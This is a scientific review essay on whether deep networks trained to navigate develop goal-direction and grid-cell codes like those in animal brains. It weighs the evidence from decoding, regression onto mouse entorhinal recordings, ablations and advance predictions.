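Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, trained agents by reinforcement learning on two tasks: reaching a goal at a fixed place in the world ("guidance") and reaching a visible cue ("aiming"). Place-like allocentric units tended to appear in guidance, and egocentric vector signals appeared in aiming when the agent used an egocentric strategy.

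This is the closest match to bats' goal-direction cells among agents trained without a grid layer. But an agent that can see the cue can get its direction from the image, whereas the bats' neurons stayed tuned to a goal behind a curtain. The aiming result shows that reward can lead a network to represent the direction of something in view, which is easier than representing the direction of a remembered goal.

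In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) used a task that depends more on memory. Their recurrent agent moved through random mazes of 10 by 10 squares, saw only the 3 by 3 squares around it, and received sparse rewards. Each time it reached the goal, the program returned it to the start but left its memory intact, so it could take a shorter route on the next attempt. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. Jin and Jia say the narrow view and sparse rewards forced the network to accumulate evidence over time. If the agent's inputs did not include the goal's coordinates, the network would have had to work out any goal signal itself.

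When Jin and Jia projected the network's activity into two or three dimensions, it often formed a ring. States with the same direction lay close together on the ring, and distance to the goal sometimes varied from the inner edge to the outer edge. They read this as a distributed code for direction and distance.

A ring is less surprising because the researchers sampled activity from stable cycles, in which the agent repeated the same route and the network returned to the same states. Repeating activity must trace a closed loop, whatever it encodes, and a closed loop can easily look like a ring in a projection. The distance to the goal also shrinks steadily on each lap, so a network that only tracked its progress along a familiar route would show a gradient too. Decoding the goal's direction when the agent has just been moved to an unexpected place would be a better test.

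Jin and Jia also turned each path into a small image, found the combinations of neural activity that best matched these images, and disturbed those combinations. The network's paths became twice as long and its success rate halved. The network therefore needs this activity to navigate, but the activity matched the shape of whole paths, so the experiment does not isolate signals for the goal's direction or distance.

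In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues studied agents that foraged instead of pursuing a single goal. Each agent saw a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96-square arena and earned reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. After exploring, it returned to food patches it had found earlier, often by direct routes, although the program never gave it a list of their locations.

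The researchers used ridge regression to decode where the agent had been and where it would be some steps later. They could decode position relative to the starting point, but not in egocentric coordinates. Future position is similar to a goal signal, since an agent heading to a patch will soon be there. But a decoder could also predict the next few steps from the agent's current direction of travel, so the decoding can succeed even if the network does not represent a destination.

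Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained some of these agents to output their own position. Agents without this training did as well in small arenas but worse in large ones, which the researchers attribute to their inability to predict where they were. Reward alone may therefore be a poor way to train agents to track their position over long distances, which they must do to compute the vector to a remembered place.

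### How closely do the signals match?

In bats and rats, the main evidence for goal-vector signals comes from single neurons, each tested against shuffled data, whereas in agents it comes mostly from decoders or projections applied to a whole network. This may reflect the researchers' methods more than a real difference between animals and agents, since few have tested an agent's units for goal tuning as strictly as Sarel and colleagues tested neurons. Such a test would not be difficult. Wijmans and colleagues found that 10 of the 3,072 values in their agent's memory were enough to detect collisions with 96% accuracy, and researchers could use the same method to look for a small set of units that carry the goal's direction.

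The reference frames do not match neatly either. The tuned cells in bats and rats are egocentric, the rats' theta sweeps are allocentric, and the fly's circuit converts one frame into the other. Banino and colleagues decoded the compass direction to the goal, which is allocentric. They therefore did not test for the signal that Sarel and colleagues found, and a linear decoder that finds one may miss the other. The cosine of the egocentric angle is

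cos(α − φ) = cos α cos φ + sin α sin φ

which contains products of goal and heading terms. A weighted sum of units that encode α and φ separately cannot produce these products. Researchers would have to run decoders for both frames on the same activity, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues did for position.

The actions available to an agent also affect which reference frame it needs. If it moves by turning left or right, its output has to depend on which side the goal is on, so a good navigator will almost inevitably have some egocentric signal near its output. An agent that chooses among north, south, east and west does not need one. An egocentric signal is therefore weak evidence that a network resembles the hippocampus, unless the signal appears well before the output or persists when the agent is not about to turn.

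Goal signals do not seem to require grid-like units. The fly's circuit compares two angles and does not need a lattice. In Banino and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a stored place code kept most of the benefit of knowing the goal. Wijmans and colleagues did not determine whether their networks contain grid-like units. The recordings in bats and rats do not show whether goal tuning in mammals depends on grid cells, because the researchers did not disrupt those cells to see whether the tuning survived.

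The causal evidence that animals steer by goal signals is strongest in flies. Mussells Pires and colleagues activated small groups of the neurons that encode the goal direction, and the flies then walked in the direction the experimenters had chosen. Westeinde and colleagues also stimulated cells in the steering circuit during navigation. In bats and rats, the neural signal changed when researchers moved the goal, which shows that the signal follows the goal but not that the animal steers by it.

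Rats' errors provide some further evidence. Cells with sinks fired less towards the goal before a wrong choice, even before the rat could see which platforms were available. But the rats also spent more of that time looking away from the goal, so inattention could explain both the weaker firing and the mistake. Yu and colleagues found that sweeps pointed to the goal more consistently before correct choices, with no significant difference in the rats' behaviour during the wait. The direction of a sweep did not predict which way the rat would turn or move next, so sweeps may inform a later decision rather than the next movement.

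Agents should be the easiest subjects for a causal test, because a researcher can set any unit to any value. The closest parallel to the fly experiment is Banino and colleagues' substitution of a false goal code, but they changed an input they had designed. A comparable test in an agent trained by reward alone would find the activity that encodes a remembered goal's direction, rotate that direction by 90 degrees inside the network, and check whether the agent sets off at a right angle to its old course. The experiments on the agents described here do not include that test.

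## Does the resemblance show that brains and networks converge?

Bats and birds evolved wings separately, and biologists explain the similarity by the problem both had to solve. The argument for convergence in grid cells is similar. Evolution and experience shaped the brain, whereas backpropagation shaped the network, and these processes have little in common. If brains and networks both develop hexagonal lattices, the best explanation may be their shared task. Cueva and Wei suggested in 2018 that grid cells and neighbouring cell types might be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in circuits with many recurrent connections.

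Sorscher and colleagues also point out that researchers have found hexagonal firing in mice, rats and bats, a similar pattern for gaze position in monkeys, and indirect signs of one in human brain imaging, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one species. They add that very different networks learned the same kinds of pattern when they had the same targets and constraints. Training searches a wider range of circuits than a theorist would think of, so a solution that many networks reach may be one that the problem requires.

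The resemblance is evidence of convergence only to the extent that the networks developed grid-like units independently of what was known about brains. If someone had bred bats to look like birds, the bats' wings would be poor evidence of what flight requires. The designers of these networks knew what grid cells look like, and in the large sweeps, lattices appeared mainly where the designer had chosen a training target that favours them.

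### Predicting the neurons of a mouse

A comparison that doesn't start from lattices might avoid this problem. Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (*Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, 2021) asked how well a network's units could predict the activity of recorded neurons of every kind. Most neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex are not clear grid, border or head-direction cells, and a model of the region should account for them too.

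The researchers used recordings of 620 cells from 12 mice that foraged for scattered cereal in an arena 1 m on a side. They first measured how well the activity of one mouse's cells predicts the activity of another's. For each cell, they fitted a weighted sum of the activity maps of the other mouse's cells, using a random 20% of the positions in the arena, and tested it on the remaining 80%. They used ElasticNet, a linear regression with two penalties, one that shrinks all the weights and one that pushes many of them to zero. They chose the strength of each penalty separately for each cell, based on the data.

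The predicted and actual maps typically correlated above 0.8. Pairing each cell with the single most similar cell in the other mouse captured only about half of the variability. Irregular cells were as predictable as grid cells, which suggests their patterns are not just noise.

Nayebi and colleagues then used networks in place of the other mouse to predict the recorded cells, varying the recurrent design, the activation function and the readout target. Their best network had gated recurrent units with ReLU activation and learned to output simulated place cells. It predicted the recorded cells about as well as other mice did, capturing nearly 100% of the variance that the researchers considered explainable. A version trained in a 2.2 m arena still captured 90%. On a 4 m virtual track, with data from 2,861 cells in eight mice, a network trained in the open arena reached 82%. Adding visual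 cues to its input closed most of the remaining gap.

Training contributed to these scores, because untrained versions of the same networks did worse. A model made only of grid patterns, which the researchers extracted from simulated place cells much as Dordek and colleagues had, predicted the population poorly. The best network's mixture of high and low gridness scores was also statistically indistinguishable from that of the mice. For most other designs, however, the untrained network matched the mice better on this measure than the trained one did, which counts against the idea that solving the task makes a network more like the brain.

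### What a high score can hide

Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled that networks of this kind could predict entorhinal neurons almost perfectly. The networks have few grid-like units and a single lattice spacing, and their training targets don't resemble real place cells.

They conjectured that the score partly reflects how varied a network's activity maps are. A regression with a richer set of maps to combine can fit more patterns, whatever produced the maps. They measured this variety with the participation ratio,

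D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activity along its i-th principal component. If ten components have equal variance, D is 10. If one component has a variance of 8 and two others have a variance of 1 each, D is only about 1.5.

The first evidence came from Schaeffer and colleagues, who retrained five recurrent designs with ReLU units, using five seeds for each, and compared their average dimensionality with the scores Nayebi and colleagues had published. Designs with higher dimensionality had higher scores, but the comparison appears to have only five points. They could not repeat the original regression because the analysis code was not public, and they cautioned that the correlation was not yet strong evidence.

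By 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues could cite two independent groups that had found a similar relationship, one in recordings from macaque visual cortex and the other in brain imaging of people listening to sounds. In both, a network's score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its dimensionality. These results make the pattern more credible, but not its interpretation. If the brain's activity is also high-dimensional, a high-dimensional network resembles the brain more in at least that respect and may deserve its higher score.

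Nayebi and colleagues' controls suggest that dimensionality explains some but not all of the result. The fit was poor when they kept only a few components of the simulated place-cell activity. When they included every component, it rose to about half of the explainable variance, still well short of the best trained networks.

The way they divided the data could also favour rich sets of maps. They chose the 20% of positions used in the fit at random, so a test position away from the walls had an 83% chance of being next to at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁸, for eight neighbours). Activity maps are smooth, so a regression can do fairly well by interpolating between neighbours. Holding out a whole region of the floor would be a harder test.

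Linear regression can also hide the difference between grid-like and striped units. Every map in an idealised three-wave grid module is a combination of the same six striped waves, so a network with only striped units could get a perfect score. Nayebi and colleagues recognised this risk and tried to limit the mapping's flexibility, but for most cells the best fit used little or no penalty for drawing on many units.

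Nayebi and colleagues' own silencing experiment shows that the score is a poor guide to mechanism. The two best networks predicted the mouse data about equally well. In the network with simpler gates, silencing units with a gridness above 0.3 did slightly more harm than silencing the same number of irregular units, but in the LSTM network it did slightly less. No effect exceeded a few per cent, even though the grid-like units made up more than a fifth of the layer. The researchers proposed a similar experiment in animals to settle the disagreement.

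Later work has mostly extended the criticism. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, a position paper, argues that researchers who select networks by these scores are rediscovering the general properties of linear regression. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes the related concern that linear mappings are too flexible to distinguish the brain's mechanism from alternatives, and discusses stricter mappings. In vision, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that predict neurons' responses well can differ greatly in how well they generate images that control those neurons. None of this work directly tests whether dimensionality produced the entorhinal scores.

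Nayebi and colleagues did not believe that their best network was identical to the entorhinal cortex, and they thought that foraging in an empty box might be too easy a test. A more complex environment could make the right model easier to find, because fewer wrong models would fit.

### Many objectives, one code

Schaeffer and colleagues raise a logical problem that better measurements would not remove. Several objectives can have the same best solution, so even if a network and a brain had exactly the same tuning, the match would not show which objective the brain is optimising. Hexagonal maps have come from compressing place-cell activity, preserving distances and predicting sensory signals, among other objectives.

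One objective can also have many equally good solutions, so even a researcher who knew the brain's objective might not find its code by training a network on that objective. The brain's solution may depend on energy use, the number of neurons available, the requirements of other regions, and chance events in evolution. The solution a network learns depends on its own constraints and the path gradient descent takes.

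A simple linear network shows how wide this freedom can be. Suppose it follows

h(t+1) = W h(t) + B u(t), y(t) = D h(t)

where h is the activity of its units, u is the velocity and y is the output. Take any invertible matrix R and replace h with Rh, W with RWR⁻¹, B with RB and D with DR⁻¹. The output is exactly the same for every path, but each unit's map is now a different mixture of the old ones. Lattices can become irregular patches without any effect on navigation.

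Requiring activity to be nonnegative removes much of this freedom, because most such mixtures would make some units' activity negative. Dorrell and Whittington note that every successful grid model they review has a constraint that makes the choice of mixture matter. Whether single units show lattices therefore depends on the constraint as well as the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that some resemblances are easier to predict. If solving a difficult task requires a few underlying variables, both brains and networks will probably represent them somewhere in their population activity. In their example, any system that can find ripe apples in colour photographs would form some representation of round red objects. For path integration, the obvious shared variable is position. Predicting that both will represent position is not very informative, because a network that outputs its position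 accurately must represent it in some form.

Dorrell and Whittington think that models of what a code is for can do better than this, because a researcher can change one requirement and see which properties of the code disappear. Earlier theorists had shown that several grid modules encode position much more accurately than place cells with single fields, and many thought efficiency explained the grid code. But a search over possible codes found that cells with several randomly placed fields would be even more efficient. This suggested that path integration was the missing requirement.

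Requiring a network to match several properties at once also rules out some objectives. Compressing place cells, for example, can explain hexagons but not a shared orientation. The 2026 synthesis relies on this kind of elimination. It can show that a set of requirements is sufficient to produce grid modules, but another set might also be sufficient, and the brain's code might have arisen for other reasons.

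Schaeffer and colleagues don't reject this use of models, but they ask researchers to report which conditions produce a kind of tuning and which don't. In 2022 they proposed their own requirements, including a very large coding range and the ability to correct errors. The two sides disagree more about what to conclude from the early networks than about how to proceed.

### Are the cell types needed?

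The convergence argument assumes that place cells, border cells and other spatial cell types are meaningful solutions to a spatial problem. Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love challenge this in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. They showed views from positions in a virtual environment to networks designed for object recognition, which had never learned to navigate. Many units resembled place, border or head-direction cells. Such units also appeared in networks with random, untrained connections, and the researchers could still decode spatial information from the remaining units after excluding them.

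This is a case of similar tuning without a shared task. The view changes gradually as an observer moves or turns, so a unit that responds to certain views will often respond in one region, near one wall or in one direction. A regular lattice is harder to get this way, because views from distant lattice points need not have anything in common. The result therefore challenges claims about place and border cells more strongly than claims about grid cells.

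The second part of the argument, that the cell types are superfluous, relies on decoding by an outside observer, who may be able to extract position from cells that the animal's own circuits don't use for navigation. Nayebi and colleagues' silencing results give the argument some independent support, since their grid-like units were hardly more important than the irregular ones. Dorrell and Whittington draw the opposite lesson from the field's history, arguing that a few properties of single neurons have been remarkably good at ruling out theories.

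### Predictions made before the data

Attractor models made predictions that experiments later confirmed. Dorrell and Whittington point out that one early model proposed a periodic code for space before anyone had discovered grid cells, although it predicted square lattices. Later attractor models implied that the joint activity of a grid module should form a torus, and that the relationships between its cells should persist when the environment or the animal's state changes.

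Gardner and colleagues tested this in 2022 by recording hundreds of grid cells at once. The activity of each module did form a torus, and the cells kept their positions on it across environments and during sleep.

The sleep result is the more demanding part of the test, because while an animal explores, the activity of a module's cells will trace a torus whatever circuit produces their lattice. In sleep the animal isn't moving through space, so a circuit that only passes on spatial input need not preserve the torus. An attractor circuit should preserve it, because its internal connections allow only certain patterns of activity.

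The discovery also depended on cell types, because the torus belongs to the grid cells of one module and researchers had to identify and group those cells before they could see it. Cell types can therefore help researchers discover a mechanism even when they aren't needed to decode position.

However, the torus is evidence about the circuit and does not explain why the brain uses it. Sorscher and colleagues observe that the hand-wired models assume a lattice from the start, so they cannot show that a lattice is the best solution to any problem. Trained networks were supposed to explain why the brain uses one. Some of them also have toroidal activity, but theorists had expected this in the brain for more than a decade, so it is not a new prediction.

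Predictions from the trained networks have less experimental support. Cueva and Wei's prediction about rats raised in square enclosures and the conflicting predictions about silencing grid cells still need experimental tests. Nayebi and colleagues offered an explanation for older recordings in which rewards had altered entorhinal maps. When they gave their network the velocities of an animal heading for a reward, without changing its connections, its activity matched the recordings much better. Part of the effect may therefore come from how the animals moved. This hypothesis is useful, but it explains recordings that already existed, so the match doesn't confirm a prediction.

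Theories of optimal codes have done somewhat better. Dorrell and colleagues predicted small rotations between neighbouring modules, and Dorrell and Whittington cite both older measurements and ones from 2025 that support this. The prediction came from mathematical analysis of an objective rather than from a particular trained network.

Sorscher and colleagues report that trained networks fit neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models, but the hand-designed models have made more impressive predictions that were confirmed. If the networks fit better partly because their units are more varied, the confirmed predictions should count as stronger evidence than the fit.

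### Separating convergence from design

Noise baselines could make the regression scores easier to interpret. Researchers have compared single activity maps with blurred noise, but they could also run the regression on a whole population of noise maps, with the blur adjusted to match a trained network's dimensionality. If the noise predicted the mouse neural activity equally well, the score would not be evidence that the task had made the network brain-like. If the trained network still did better, the dimensionality objection would be much weaker.

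Sweeps are most informative when they vary the task separately from how the network's output encodes position. If the task explains a property, that property should persist across reasonable encodings and disappear when the network no longer has to track movement. In the results so far, the shared orientation of a module meets these conditions much better than the hexagonal pattern does.

Ablations are useful here when they compare the same intervention in a network and in an animal. A network that tracks position with band-like units should fail differently from one that uses a sheet of grid cells, even if their maps are similar. Standard trained networks and the brain appear to use different mechanisms, which already counts against convergence at that level, though they could still converge on the same code.

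Advance predictions are the best protection against a designer's knowledge of the answer influencing the network. A group could finalize its network, publish the activity it predicts in an environment where no one has recorded, and let others run the experiment. Recordings in three-dimensional space have provided something close to this test for the mathematical theories. Dorrell and Whittington report that when these theories are extended beyond flat surfaces, they almost always predict several modules of densely packed lattices. In recordings from animals moving through three-dimensional spaces, the cells instead had several fields that appeared irregularly scattered. The fields may have some hidden order, but they did not form the regular lattice the theories predicted.
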